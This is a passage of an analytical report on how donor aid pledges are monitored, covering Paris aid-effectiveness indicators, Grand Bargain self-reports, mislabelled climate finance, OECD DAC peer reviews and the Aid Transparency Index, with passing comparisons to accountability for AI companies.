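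In 2008 the OECD called untying "an area of unalloyed success". It reported that the untied share of aid in the 33 original countries had risen from 75% in 2005 to 88% in 2006. Three years later, it gave the 2005 share as 87% for a slightly different set of countries, explaining that it had adjusted the figures after publishing the earlier surveys, based on final data on tying. Against the new baseline, 88% is a gain of one point rather than 13, so most of the reported success came from incomplete data, though the 2006 figure may have needed correcting too.

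The untied share also depends on what donors include in bilateral aid, most clearly in Nigeria. According to the 2008 survey, Nigeria received $7.35 billion of bilateral aid in 2006, 99% of it untied. Its core aid, which excludes debt relief and humanitarian aid, was about $1 billion. Most of the rest was almost certainly debt relief, which involves no purchases and so gives no evidence of where a donor lets its money be spent. Without Nigeria, the untied share across the surveyed countries drops from 90% to 87%.

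Even an accurate figure would describe only the rules. The survey did not cover which firms won the contracts, so it cannot show how often untied contracts still went to companies from the donor's country. One ordinary reason this might happen is that a donor running the tender itself may use its own rules and language, which firms at home already know.

The survey's closest check on untying is the share of government-sector aid that went through the recipient's own procurement system. In 2007 this was 44%, about half the untied share. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, donors reported 94% of their bilateral aid as untied but sent 1% of aid for the government through its procurement system. The two measures cover different pools of aid and different years, and a donor can run a fair and open tender itself. Still, the gap shows how much of the buying donors controlled after formally untying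 the money.

Untying also leaves other obstacles in place. Perakis gives the example of a donor-funded project in Vietnam, where buying five vehicles took 18 months and 150 government workers because the aid agencies had different procurement policies. The managers of the 2011 evaluation commissioned a separate study of how untying affected development, which a figure on tying rules does not measure.

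### How an indicator comes apart from its aim

People choose an indicator because it usually tracks something they care about but cannot easily measure. For example, donors that trust a government tend to use its treasury, so use of the treasury is a reasonable sign of trust. But once ministers judge donors by their use of the treasury, donors have a reason to increase it in any way the definition allows, and the easiest way may leave the underlying problem unsolved. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

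An official filling in an ambiguous form to a deadline will often choose the interpretation that makes the agency look better, and may sincerely believe it is correct. Four properties of the Paris indicators affected how much room officials had to do this. The ratings here are judgements based on the definitions and the cases above.

| Indicator | Room for interpretation | Who controls the result | What it records | Who else holds the data |
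|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-ordinated technical co-operation | Wide | Mostly the donor | A judgement about a programme | Ministries, in part |
| Parallel project offices | Moderate | Mostly the donor | How an office is set up | The host ministry |
| Aid on budget | Narrow | Donor and government | An entry in a document | The survey used both sides' figures |
| Use of finance systems | Fairly narrow | Mostly the donor | The route the money took | The treasury and audit office |
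| Untied aid | Fairly narrow | The donor | A rule about purchases | The recipient, in part |

If a donor alone decides whether its aid is tied, it is fair to blame the donor when the aid stays tied. But a donor with that control usually also decides whether the aid is reported as tied. The indicator for aid recorded in the recipient government's budget is hard to manipulate, but a bad score may be the government's doing rather than the donor's.

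Having a second party with its own records seems to matter a great deal. For most indicators, the survey used the donor's figure, and others could object to it. For aid on budget and aid paid on schedule, the OECD compared donors' figures with governments'. Donors made almost no progress on these two indicators between 2005 and 2010. One explanation is that neither side could inflate the result alone. Another is that both indicators require two bureaucracies to exchange information on time, which is hard even when both are honest. Two indicators are too few to decide between these explanations, and donors did little better on joint missions, which they reported themselves.

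Donors can meet some indicators on paper. A donor can add a sentence about untying aid to a contract, or a forecast to a budget, and keep working as before. To send money through the recipient government's treasury, however, it has to give up some control over that money. An AI company can likewise publish a safety framework without changing what it does, but holding back a dangerous model requires it to act differently.

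Owen Barder, Perakis's co-author on the article about the 2011 results, went further in a reply to a reader. He thought the Paris indicators were mostly good signs of a healthy aid system, but that pushing donors to improve them was like fiddling with a car's speedometer to make it go faster. Tanzania's government, for example, had got donors to follow the Paris principles fairly closely, yet nobody seemed to think that aid achieved more there than elsewhere. He argued that the real causes of the aid system's problems were poor incentives and a lack of transparency and accountability.

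The reader was not convinced, and argued that if donors in Tanzania had cut some pointless administration, the aid should be worth more. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that out of every $10, donors and the government had each spent $2 on running costs and now each spent $1. Then $8 would reach its purpose instead of $6, and people who looked only at what the remaining money bought might never notice. The objection is a good one, because less paperwork is worth having for its own sake, even if it does not solve the aid system's problems. But the objection holds only if the indicators measured a real reduction in paperwork, which the reader also doubted.

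### The case for counting simple things

Process indicators, which record how donors work rather than what their aid achieves, are cheaper to collect and harder for donors to explain away. The 2008 survey got most of its data on donors from 22 questions, asked in the same form in 54 countries. Measuring the effect of aid on poverty or health would have cost far more. Donors could also have blamed bad results on drought or a change of government, but they have fewer excuses for opening another parallel office.

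Such indicators can also change sooner than poverty rates, but not immediately. The OECD notes that donors can usually fold a project office into a ministry only when they negotiate a new agreement, and that it would be unreasonable to expect large changes in less than five years, which is how long the Paris deadline gave them. The OECD also warned in 2011 that donors might follow the indicators too rigidly. But governments found uses for them that the Paris ministers had not planned. Malawi, for example, uses the aid-on-budget indicator to see which parts of its national plan donors are paying for, including small donors and those outside the DAC.

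Simple indicators are also easier to check against one another. The claim of 89% co-ordination in one Asian country looked doubtful because the same survey had asked for a written account. The number of parallel project offices can likewise be checked against use of the government's finance systems, since a donor that really hands work over to a government should need fewer offices and put more money through the treasury. In Vietnam, the number of offices fell from 111 to 58 between 2005 and 2007, and use of the finance systems rose from 32% to 63%. In Egypt, the number of offices fell more steeply, from 100 to 32, but use of the finance systems also fell, from 28% to 12%. Egypt's figures show that donors were not handing their money over to the government, although the count of offices alone would have suggested that they were. The figures do not prove that donors relabelled their offices,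 because projects may simply have ended.

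## How far can pledgers be trusted to report on themselves?

In the Paris surveys, officials in partner countries could dispute the figures that donors supplied. Other schemes, including the Grand Bargain and the health aid scorecards, have relied more on pledgers' own reports. In climate finance, donors label their own projects as climate-related, and researchers have since checked the labels. These labels give by far the best evidence of how accurately pledgers report on themselves, because donors publish a description of each project beside its label and anyone can compare the two.

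### The Grand Bargain: self-reports with an outside author

From 2021 to 2023, signatories of the Grand Bargain filled in a spreadsheet and a narrative template each year. The spreadsheet covered figures such as the share of funding that covered more than one year. Development Initiatives' *Final proposal for revised Grand Bargain 3.0 self-reporting* (2024) reproduces one of the narrative questions, which asked signatories to "briefly explain how the outcomes contribute" to better funding. This wording encourages signatories to list their successes.

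The independent reviewers had more evidence than these answers. For the last yearly report, *The Grand Bargain in 2022*, Metcalfe-Hough, Fenton and Manji (2023) worked from 59 self-reports and interviewed 58 signatories and seven outside experts. They also used a survey of local aid organisations and surveys of people living through crises, so those receiving aid had some chance to contradict the signatories. The Grand Bargain's own steering group commissioned the work, and Germany's foreign ministry and the Norwegian Refugee Council, whose head then chaired the Grand Bargain, paid for it. The reviewers still found an "ongoing failure" to increase funding to local organisations substantially, though they credited donors with providing more multi-year and flexible money. They said their biggest difficulty, as in earlier years, was the quality of the data that signatories had reported.

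Pledgers may lack the information they need to report on themselves, as the promise on local funding shows. Signatories had promised that 25% of humanitarian money would reach local and national organisations, either directly or through one intermediary. Devex's *Why the Grand Bargain failed to deliver its promise of local funding* reports that seven years later it was still unclear how to calculate the share. The independent reviewers put direct funding at 1.8% in 2022, and Development Initiatives, a research organisation, put it at 1.2%. Neither figure can be compared with the 25% target, which also counts money that passes through an intermediary. A donor that gives a UN agency an unrestricted grant may have to estimate how much of it the agency passes on. This weakens a common argument for self-reports, that the promiser knows things outsiders do not.

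The reviewers presented their findings at the signatories' annual meeting in 2023. IASC's *Grand Bargain Annual Meeting 2023* reports that signatories then announced further actions, which the secretariat listed on a public web page. In *Job not yet done* (2022), the Catholic aid charity CAFOD pressed donors and agencies before they met by quoting the previous year's report, which had criticised "entrenched policy positions". Networks of local organisations asked for further reviews, with an independent baseline study of each signatory's record on local funding and partnerships and a follow-up every year.

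The signatories instead agreed to simplify the self-reports, and the yearly independent report ended, though they planned another for 2026. Development Initiatives led the redesign and weighed more than 280 comments from 38 signatories. Some changes made the reports stricter. For example, signatories now had to break their funding down into four levels of flexibility, where the old form had combined the two most flexible levels. But the new form had no indicators for three of the newer topics, because signatories had not yet agreed on their aims. Several signatories also asked to count money restricted to one country, but otherwise flexible, as good-quality funding. This is a reasonable request, since such money is useful to an agency, but granting it would have raised some signatories' scores without any change in what they gave. Development Initiatives left the question for later.

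Much of this reporting didn't have to depend on trust. A UN database already has fields for the length and flexibility of each grant, and all signatories had promised to publish such data there or through a similar scheme. Only a few donors and hardly any aid agencies did so systematically.

Bena sees the same drift in the Grand Bargain and the Global Partnership. Both increasingly monitored promises so that members could learn from one another, and self-reports and exchanges of good practice replaced third-party scrutiny. As a result, monitoring no longer held anyone to account. Bena was an insider in both schemes and co-ordinated the Grand Bargain talks on multi-year funding in 2022. That role gave Bena a good view of how donors behave in meetings, but it also meant negotiating with the donors the thesis criticises. The interviews in the thesis are with selected insiders, not a sample,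 so they cannot show how widely others share this view.

### Health scorecards: common measures, unverified data

The International Health Partnership avoided some of these problems by agreeing on its measures first, twelve for donors and ten for governments. IHP+Results, the consortium that graded the signatories, checked that they had applied the definitions consistently but did not verify their figures. Each donor reported on the countries where it considered itself active and used a baseline year from 2005 to 2007, depending on what data it had.

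Even so, donors reported some unflattering results. Shorten and colleagues, writing about their own exercise, found that the share of health aid committed for three years or more had fallen from 75% to 70%, and the share going through countries' own procurement systems from 60% to 53%. Both measures concern amounts of money, which leave limited room for interpretation.

Donors did much better on measures that called for judgement. Every donor that supplied data said it had met the target for co-ordinated support to build skills and institutions. This target resembles the Paris indicator on which donors had relabelled existing work, and Shorten and colleagues listed it among the measures that had proved less useful than expected. Similarly, 58% of donors said they judged their health aid mainly by the country's own results framework, yet some of them were also asking the country for extra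 indicators.

The scores could also be unfair to a donor. Norway showed no progress on five targets, the worst result of any donor, partly because it had moved money from health projects into countries' general budgets. The Paris principles encourage this change, but the method could not properly score it. A written explanation beside the figures would have helped, but IHP+Results lacked the resources to collect such evidence.

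For the next round, in 2012, IHP+Results planned to gather the data inside partner countries, have people there discuss the draft results, and have local universities or civil society groups verify them. The number of participating countries rose from 10 to 19. Shorten and colleagues expected published scores to change behaviour through peer pressure and public scrutiny, but this was a theory that a single round could not test.

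### Climate aid: checking the labels

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries, without agreeing on what would count. Most of them fell back on the Rio markers, labels that the DAC introduced in 1998 to describe what aid projects were for. Carbon Brief's *COP29* points out that these labels were not meant to measure how much climate finance a country had given. A project scores 2 if climate is a principal objective, 1 if it is a significant objective among others, and 0 if it is neither. Most donors count the full budget of a project that scores 2, but each donor chooses what share to count for a project that scores 1.

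The staff who design a project usually choose its label, and a second team often checks it. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, which draws on interviews with officials who were willing to talk, reports that the OECD also checks some donors' projects line by line. The OECD does not publish those checks and cannot correct a label.

Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, examined 636,962 projects that 21 donors had reported between 1995 and 2008. Donors had labelled 10,414 projects as climate-related, including a Belgian "Love movie festival" and Swiss work on earthquake safety. Michaelowa and Michaelowa searched project titles and descriptions for climate terms, read the tens of thousands of matches, and rechecked labelled projects that the search had missed. About 31% of the labelled projects clearly had nothing to do with climate change,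 and another 28% had descriptions too thin to tell.

The error rate depends heavily on how strictly one reads the rules. It rises to 59% if a thin description counts against the donor. At the time, the label officially covered only efforts to limit greenhouse gases, not efforts to adapt to climate change, and by that standard 73% of the labels were wrong or impossible to confirm.

Donors also made mistakes that did them no good. They left the label off 3,254 projects that did help to limit greenhouse gases, more than half of all such projects in the data. An agency trying to look green would hardly have missed so many, so haste and confusion must explain a lot of the errors. But politics also seems to have played a part. In most of the paper's statistical models, donors labelled more projects, regardless of content, when green parties held more seats in parliament, and mislabelled fewer under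 left-wing governments. One extra percentage point of green seats went with a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of projects labelled, which is not negligible given that donors labelled only 1.6% of their projects overall.

The OECD objected that keywords miss relevant projects, that donors may know more than the public description says, and that a count of projects gives a tiny grant the same weight as a huge loan. It also pointed out that labelling had been voluntary in the earlier years. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, addressed several of these objections by reading the entries for all 5,200 projects that donors had labelled as adaptation in 2012. They found no explicit adaptation aim in 66% of them and too little information in another 8%. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion for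 these projects, but only $2.35 billion appeared to be for adaptation.

The objection remained that donors have more information about their projects than outside reviewers do. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2023), in *Estimating Overreporting in the Creditor Reporting System on Climate Adaptation Finance*, estimated how much this matters. They trained a text classifier on the judgements of Weikmans and colleagues, then ran it on projects that experts for the charity CARE had re-scored using detailed project information. Working only from the public descriptions, the classifier marked 54% of these projects as over-reported, meaning that the donor's score was too high, whereas CARE's experts marked 22%.

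Borst and colleagues then applied the classifier to 46,280 adaptation projects from the five largest donors between 2010 and 2019, and it marked 75% as over-reported. Based on the CARE comparison, they multiplied this by about 0.43 to get 32%. The plausible range is wide, from 20% to 48%, because CARE's sample had only 117 projects. *Enhancing Transparency and Accountability in Climate Finance Mobilization* (Gurresø and Jackson, 2025) cites the 32% as a rate for all providers' climate finance, although the data cover only adaptation projects from five donors.

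More complete records do not settle every disagreement, however. Denmark's auditor general looked at reviews of the country's climate aid from 2016 to 2018. The reviewers disagreed with the original label on more than half of the commitments, sometimes because Denmark had claimed too little. Denmark had followed the OECD's guidance, but the guidance leaves enough to judgement to allow this much disagreement. Donors can also score the same funding differently. Between 2013 and 2016, Sweden, Denmark and Japan all gave general funding to the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which Sweden scored 2 for adaptation, Denmark 1 and Japan 0.

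Years of published criticism have had a modest effect. The OECD issued a handbook with suggested labels for each sector and ran workshops for officials. Development Initiatives found that the match between donors' labels and the handbook's suggested labels for limiting emissions rose from 50% in 2010 to 74% in 2022. But most of that rise came in 2011, and a label that fits the sector can still be wrong for the project. Borst and colleagues found no significant overall change in over-reporting during the 2010s, though the share of British projects that their classifier flagged fell from 73% to 46%.

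Better labelling can also make climate aid appear to grow faster than it did. Donors used to leave the climate label off many renewable energy projects. When Development Initiatives applied the labelling habits of 2022 to earlier years, the growth in climate-labelled aid for renewable energy shrank from 268% to 127%. The rest of the apparent growth came from donors labelling their projects more thoroughly.

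Weikmans and colleagues proposed that the recipient country and then an international committee should confirm each label before the money counts. Governments have adopted no such check. Gurresø and Jackson wrote in 2025 that donors still report on themselves and nobody independently verifies the data.

### When a self-report is worth having

The best argument for self-reports is that insiders can see more, and the CARE comparison supports it. Outsiders who relied on public descriptions found more than twice as many errors as experts with better information did. But those experts still thought donors had overstated about one project in five, which is a lot for figures that governments use to show they have kept a promise.

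Another argument for self-reports is that they take less work than assessing every project closely. One official told Development Initiatives that even the thought of working out each project's climate share was tiring, and Weikmans and colleagues had the resources for only one round of coding. Computers have weakened this argument, at least where donors publish text to check. Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022), in *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance*, ran a classifier over 2.7 million aid projects and identified 82,023 as climate finance, worth $80 billion. They concluded that the true total may be much lower than donors' labels suggest.

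There is less evidence that reporting changes the organisation that does it. Officials described teams of checkers who challenged colleagues for labelling a project as climate-related merely because they had designed it with the environment in mind. Such challenges correct the label but do not change the project. Jan Egeland, who chaired the Grand Bargain until 2023, wrote that it had led many organisations to make changes they would not otherwise have made. He had an interest in saying so, and he credited pressure on the most senior executives, not the yearly reports.

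The aid record therefore supports relying on self-reports only under certain conditions. Signatories were most candid when they had to give an amount that everyone had defined beforehand. Donors to health programmes, for example, reported that they were using countries' procurement systems less. Signatories also need to publish enough detail for readers to dispute their claims. Borst and colleagues found that their classifier agreed with donors more often when the donors' descriptions were longer. Japan's descriptions were typically 78 characters long, compared with 315 for the other large donors, so they gave readers little to check. AI companies' answers in the Hiroshima reporting framework are probably also more credible when the company attaches evidence that others can examine.

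Someone with access to the files also has to check at least a sample, and that person should not be responsible for hitting the target. Several aid officials told Development Initiatives it was important that their checkers worked outside the ministries, away from the politicians who had announced ambitious totals. Finally, a mistake has to lead to a correction. When the OECD tells a donor that its labels look wrong, the donor decides whether to change them, and even a corrected label doesn't necessarily change what the donor reports to the UN.

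## What does review by peers add?

DAC members have conducted more than 500 peer reviews of one another since 1962. Each member now undergoes one every five or six years. Members must also send officials to review others, so every examiner comes from a donor that will itself be reviewed.

### From self-assessment to mid-term check

The OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023) sets out the current rules. For Italy's latest review, published by the OECD (2026), for example, Germany and Iceland each supplied two examiners, who worked with staff from the DAC's secretariat at the OECD.

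The donor first assesses itself. Under the OECD rules of 2007, it wrote a memorandum of up to 40 pages. Now it fills in a standard template on its strengths, its problems and its progress on earlier recommendations, at least eight weeks before the examiners visit its capital. Some of the organisations and governments it works with also send assessments, though the donor supplies many of the contacts. Twenty-four did so for Italy's review. The review team and the donor then agree on three to five topics. In Italy's review, these were its aid institutions, the co-ordination of its work in Africa, migration, and the role of private companies.

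The team usually spends four or five days in the donor's capital, where it meets officials, members of parliament, auditors and charities, and then three to five days in a country that receives the donor's aid. The donor proposes at least three countries, the team chooses one, and the donor's local office organises the visit. The team that reviewed Italy went to Ethiopia and consulted 113 organisations in all.

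Secretariat staff draft the report. Guido Ashoff explains in a 2013 briefing paper for the German research institute IDOS that the examiners lack the capacity to do this themselves, and that someone has to keep the reviews comparable. The examiners lead the interviews and present the findings. The donor checks the facts and discusses the main findings before the team writes its recommendations.

All DAC members can read the draft three weeks before a half-day meeting in Paris, where the donor answers questions. Right after the meeting, the examiners, the donor and the secretariat edit the text together. The committee then approves it in writing. The DAC discussed Italy's report on 12 March 2026 and approved the recommendations six days later.

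The rules "highly encourage" the donor to respond in writing within six months of publication. Two to three years after the meeting, a senior member of the secretariat spends about a day asking the government and outsiders what has changed. The next full review rates the donor's progress on every old recommendation.

### What examiners can find

Peer review takes a lot of work for one donor, but it can uncover things that an indicator would miss. In 2023 Italy's aid agency approved a manual for managing projects by their results, as the previous review had recommended. An indicator based on whether the manual existed would have recorded a success. The OECD's *Progress since the 2019 DAC peer review recommendations*, an annex to the Italian review, notes that the agency's partners see the new approach more as a compliance exercise. The examiners learned this by asking the partners, who had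 to fill in the forms.

Peer review also covers governments that would not otherwise seek outside scrutiny. No Australian government has commissioned an independent review of the aid programme since 2011. *Friendly pressure* (Hill, 2026) points out that the DAC's reviews are now the only regular external assessment of the programme as a whole.

Examiners can still miss what a specialist would notice. The annex on Italy reports that 44% of the aid Italy gave through civil society organisations in 2023 went to organisations based in developing countries, but it doesn't warn against reading this as support for local groups. *Italy's International Development Cooperation* (Zupi, 2025) had already given that warning. The paper, which came out of a think tank's check of Italy's self-assessment against official data, found that the organisations counted as based in developing countries often include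 religious bodies funded through Italian taxpayers' choices on their tax returns, and local offices of Italian or international organisations.

### Do donors carry out the recommendations?

The DAC secretariat reported that donors had partly or fully implemented 88% of peer review recommendations over two years, according to the IDOS paper. Devpolicy Blog's *Australia's aid under scrutiny* (2025) gives a more recent OECD figure of 83% since 2014. Both figures combine full and partial implementation, and individual reviews show that the difference matters.

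The table compares Italy's record with three others. The figures for Australia come from Modern Diplomacy's *Australia needs to shore up development aid to match its reinforced engagement* (2018) and from Hill, and the figures for the UK come from its OECD (2020) review.

| Donor, and year of the recommendations | Fully implemented | Partly | Not | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2013 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
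| Australia, 2018 | 31% | 54% | 15% | 85% |
| UK, 2014 | 44% | 44% | 12% | 88% |
| Italy, 2019 | 18% | 82% | 0% | 100% |

Of the four donors, Italy had at least partially implemented the largest share of its peers' recommendations but had fully implemented the smallest. None of the four had fully implemented half of their recommendations, though four reviews are too few to give an average for all donors.

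"Partially implemented" can also cover very little progress. In 2019 the DAC told Italy to reverse the fall in its aid and meet its commitments, which include giving 0.7% of national income. Aid was 0.27% of national income in 2023 and 0.29% in 2024, and the reviewers thought Italy unlikely to reach the target on current budget plans, yet they rated the recommendation partially implemented. They gave the same rating to a recommendation on comprehensive strategies for priority countries, although Italy had raised the number of those countries from 20 to 38 and had such strategies for only 11.

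What a review finds also depends on its timing. The DAC had asked Italy to put more money into programmes that fit national plans. Italy's spending on such programmes fell from $141 million in 2020 to $72 million in 2023, then rose to $235 million in 2024. Reviewers would have seen a steady decline if they had done the review one year earlier.

Recommendations about the size of the aid budget seem to be the least likely to be implemented. The 2013 review of Australia included a recommendation on reaching the country's stated goal of 0.5% of national income by 2016/17, and Australia missed the goal. In 2018 the DAC recommended an ambitious new target, which Australia did not set. By 2024 its aid had fallen to 0.19%, and the 2025 review again recommended an increase, which Hill expects the government to ignore. By contrast, one of the two recommendations that Italy fully implemented was to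 adopt an action plan for teaching the public about global issues. An aid ministry can do much of that itself, but it needs the finance ministry and the cabinet to raise the budget.

### Did the reviews cause the changes?

Implementation rates cannot show what peer review adds, because a government may have planned a reform before its peers recommended it. Officials under review may even welcome a recommendation for something they already want to do. The IDOS paper gives the merger of three German technical co-operation organisations as an example of a review's influence, since the government repeatedly cited DAC recommendations when it reformed its aid system. But a government can cite a recommendation to justify a decision it made for other reasons, and Ashoff accepts that only a close study of each case can show how much the DAC contributed.

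Donors think the reviews work. In a 2007 evaluation of the DAC, more than 90% of members rated the reviews' effect on policy as medium to very high. But these governments both conducted and underwent the reviews, and a "medium" rating doesn't require much effect.

Some evidence comes from another OECD committee, whose members review one another's efforts against the bribery of foreign officials. *Peer review and compliance with international anticorruption norms* found that people saw those reviews as good at revealing what governments do, putting pressure on them and helping them learn. The reviews were less able to make governments comply, and depended on political will. The DAC's record looks similar, though aid reviews cover a far wider range of policy and use less precise standards.

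Campaigners in the reviewed country can use a review to build political will. Cooperation Canada (2025), which represents Canadian charities, noted that many recommendations in the DAC's 2025 review of Canada matched what civil society had long asked for. Reviewers also meet legislators. The Italian news agency 9colonne reported that the examiners would meet the foreign affairs committees of both houses of parliament. For the UK's mid-term review, the OECD (2024) reviewer met the chair of the parliamentary committee on aid and spoke online with the head of the official aid watchdog.

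These contacts give critics a respected source to quote, but they do not guarantee results. In Australia, language similar to the DAC's 2018 recommendation on an aid target entered the Labor Party's platform, though the idea may have come from elsewhere. Labor won the 2022 election but did not adopt the target as policy, and the platform language did not change the government's budget.

### Are peers too kind?

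Bond's *The UK gets an 'easy ride' from the OECD-DAC* (2024) argues that the DAC's reviewers go easy on the UK. Bond represents British development charities, which have an obvious interest in a larger aid budget, but the facts it cites count against the DAC. The 2020 review praised the UK for giving 0.7% of national income and recommended that it keep doing so. The government announced a cut to 0.5% the same month the review came out. By 2023 it was also spending 28% of its aid on refugees inside the UK. The mid-term review described this as "limited progress" on the recommendation, which was too polite and also wrong, because the UK had moved in the opposite direction.

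Hill sees a subtler kind of leniency in Australia's 2025 review. Other donors were making deep cuts at the time, and Australia, which had merely kept its aid low, avoided a long discussion of how little it gave. Peers tend to judge a donor against other donors, so a poor record looks acceptable when everyone's is getting worse.

Ashoff cites the 2010 review of Germany as evidence against leniency. It criticised the country's fragmented institutions, its lack of a clear strategic purpose and its failure to meet several Paris targets. The think tank ECDPM found the language of the 2025 review of the European Union diplomatic but the recommendations surprisingly strong. Ashoff also cites the 2007 evaluation, in which more than three-quarters of DAC members rated the quality of the reports as high or very high. That rating is weak evidence against leniency, because members might rate lenient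 reports just as highly.

If donors could pick friendly examiners, the problem would be worse. In *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why?*, Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2022) tested whether they can, using 516 reviews from 1962 to 2020. They compared the pair of members that examined each donor with every other pair that could have done so. Similar voting at the UN and similar politics at home made little difference. The secretariat was more likely to choose a pair if at least one of the two was a donor of similar size to the one under review, as its guidelines suggest. Donors had somewhat more influence over which recipient country the examiners visited. The published version of the study concludes that these choices also largely followed the guidelines, but left some room for the donor's preferences.

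So donors do not seem to get their friends as examiners. But the study does not measure how tough the examiners were, and they could all be gentle because their own governments will be reviewed in turn. The DAC leaves less room for direct bargains. Ashoff notes that if one member examines another, the second will not examine the first in the next round.

Donors do negotiate the wording, as the complaint says. The donor helps choose the topics, comments on the findings before the recommendations exist, and attends the editing session. One useful safeguard is that a donor that wants to change a recommendation has to say so at the committee's meeting, in front of the other members, and cannot raise it for the first time in the editing session. Negotiation may also make a recommendation harder to disown later, since the government has accepted the text. But outsiders cannot tell how much negotiation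 weakens the reports, because they cannot compare the final version with the team's preliminary findings, which are confidential, or with the draft, which only DAC members can consult.

A donor that ignores the recommendations faces no sanctions, as the OECD (2011) stated in a notice about Spain's review. The secretariat publishes the donor's written response only if the donor agrees, and withholds the mid-term review if the donor asks. Members can press one another in meetings, but the British and Australian cases suggest that this pressure is too weak to protect an aid budget. Threatening stronger measures would probably make donors less willing to open their files, and that access is the main advantage a peer has over an outside critic.

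### When the recipient keeps the score

The governments that receive aid have a more direct interest in how donors behave, and some have had their donors assessed. Mozambique was an early example. In 2004 it signed a memorandum with the donors that paid directly into its budget, under which both sides would be assessed each year against agreed targets. Outside consultants assessed the donors. Rwanda's finance ministry later set up a similar framework for donor governments and international agencies, and compared each one's results with agreed measures such as the share of its aid on budget.

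Such a scheme has advantages over a DAC review. It assesses many donors at once, in the same country and on the same measures, so a donor cannot blame a low score on local conditions that the other donors also face. It can also be repeated every year, whereas a donor may wait six years between DAC reviews. But the agreement in Mozambique covered donors that had already chosen to put money into the government's budget. It left out donors that ran only their own projects and so had the most to change under the Paris principles.

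A donor does not have to act on a low score, and its staff in the country may be unable to because they are bound by headquarters' rules. Donors, however, can respond to a government's conduct by withholding money. Several suspended or delayed aid to Rwanda in 2012 over its alleged support for rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and donors to Mozambique's budget stopped their payments in 2016 after the discovery of large hidden loans. These were not responses to unfavourable scores, but a finance ministry that has seen donors leave over one dispute has reason to be careful about starting another.

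Perhaps for this reason, mutual assessment never became the norm the Paris ministers wanted, and only half of the original 32 countries had it by 2010.

### Who knows, who gains and who is afraid

Peer examiners and recipient governments know different things. The DAC's rules require examiners to have at least ten years' experience, so they understand how an aid ministry works and can ask its officials why a reform has stalled. However, they see the results in only one country, on a visit of less than a week that the donor's staff have arranged. The recipient government knows little about the donor's internal arguments, but it knows whether the money arrived and how many reports the donor asked for. It can also compare the many donors it deals with.

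The recipient has a better reason to be frank, because it bears the cost of unpredictable money and duplicate reports. The examiners' governments gain little from another donor's improvement, though their officials may pick up ideas to use at home. (AI companies that test each other's models have a further complication, since they compete for customers and could gain from a rival's embarrassment.)

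But the recipient also has far more to lose. In a comment on the Devpolicy Blog article, one reader suggested that Vietnam or Indonesia should review Australia, then worried that they would be afraid of "biting the hand that feeds" and proposed a country with no stake in the result, such as India or South Africa. Another reader recalled that the Pacific Islands Forum, a regional body, had tried mixed teams between 2014 and 2017. Teams that included donors, island governments and a regional civil society group reviewed Australia and New Zealand. With a mixed team, no single government has to take the blame for an unwelcome finding.

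Standard measures offer similar protection, because a ministry that fills in the same form for every donor is not singling one out. Some of the bluntest facts in Italy's review came from the Global Partnership's latest monitoring round. Italy had no active country strategy in more than half of the reporting countries, and it fully or almost fully used the financial systems of only two of the 14 countries that reported, Burkina Faso and Vietnam. The recipients supplied the figures and the DAC published them under its own name, so the facts became official without any one government having to accuse Italy.

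DAC rules allow a recipient government to observe a review, but only if the donor under review agrees. Bond wants partner countries to have a central role in peer reviews and the secretariat to have more power to challenge members. It also argues that more independent reviews will eventually be needed, because the DAC will always be a donors' club. The DAC is now reconsidering how it works. The OECD's *Consultations on the DAC Review Process* (2026) lists options that include more open meetings and a "sounding board" of partners to give regular feedback, but none of the options would let a recipient government examine a donor.

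## Why did donors respond to a ranking by a small outside group?

DAC examiners have access to an aid ministry's internal workings because the ministry agrees to it, and the ministry then helps edit what they write. Publish What You Fund, a charity in London, has no such access and does not negotiate its findings with anyone. In 2017 it had fewer than ten staff and a budget of about £600,000. Since 2012 it has regularly ranked the world's largest aid agencies in its Aid Transparency Index by how much they publish about their own aid. In response, agencies that spend billions have built new data systems.

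The ranking tracks a promise donors had made themselves. They named transparency among their principles at Busan, and many had already joined the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), which maintains a common format for publishing aid data. Before IATI began in 2008, anyone who wanted to know where aid went had to work through highly aggregated OECD spreadsheets. *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?* (Weaver 2018) quotes an official in Malawi's finance ministry who said in 2010 that the ministry did not really know where the aid in its own country was. The official asked how the government could plan schools and clinics when donors might already be building them.

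### How a donor earns its score

The Index had 39 indicators in 2016 and has 35 in the 2026 edition. Publish What You Fund's *2026 Aid Transparency Index Technical Paper* groups the current 35 into five components: an agency's plans and policies, its budgets and payments, basic facts about its projects, links to other organisations' data, and results. Each indicator has a published weight. The weighted total, out of 100, puts the agency in one of five bands: very poor (below 20), poor, fair, good or very good (80 and above).

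A donor's score depends heavily on the format of its data. For many indicators, a PDF earns 17 points out of 100, a web page 33 and a spreadsheet 50. Only data in the IATI format can earn all 100, and only if it is recent and of good quality. The same project budget can earn about six times as many points in the IATI format as in a PDF, because a computer can combine it with other donors' budgets.

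Software runs most of the tests, which leaves much less to interpretation than the Paris survey did when it asked whether objectives were "clear". Staff then check whether the files match their labels. For each of 12 indicators, they draw 12 documents or data points at random. If fewer than six pass, the donor loses all its IATI points on that indicator. Publish What You Fund keeps the pass mark low because such a small sample has a wide margin of error. A donor with 40% adequate evaluations would still have about a one in three chance of passing, and one with 60% would have about a one in six chance of failing.

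Each agency traditionally received a private first score and had about three months to act on it before the final scoring. Outside reviewers could add evidence or dispute a finding. In the last two editions before 2026, scores rose by an average of six points from the first scoring to the final one, according to Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process*. Agencies were clearly fixing their files, though the scores measure only what the Index tests.

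### What Honig and Weaver measured

Donors' scores dipped slightly in 2022, then reached a record high in 2024. Devex's *Aid Transparency Index finds a worrying U-turn* (2022) linked the dip to the pandemic. But donors were under pressure from several sources to be more transparent, so rising scores alone are weak evidence that the ranking influenced them.

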